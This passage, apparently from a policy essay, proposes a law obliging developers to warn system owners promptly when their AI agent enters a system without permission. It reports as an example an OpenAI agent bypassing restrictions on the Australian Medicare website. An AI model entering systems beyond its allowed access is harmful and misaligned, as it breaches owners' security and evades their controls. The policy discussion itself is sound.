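Warning victims is also the easiest part of this cell to fill now. A law could require developers to notify a system's owner within a few days of discovering that their agent had entered it without permission. Unauthorized entry would trigger the duty, so nobody would have to define loss of control, wait for an injury or establish the agent's goals. The operators of the Australian Medicare website waited about three months to hear that an OpenAI agent had bypassed its restrictions. Such a law would have required an earlier warning if OpenAI had noticed sooner.
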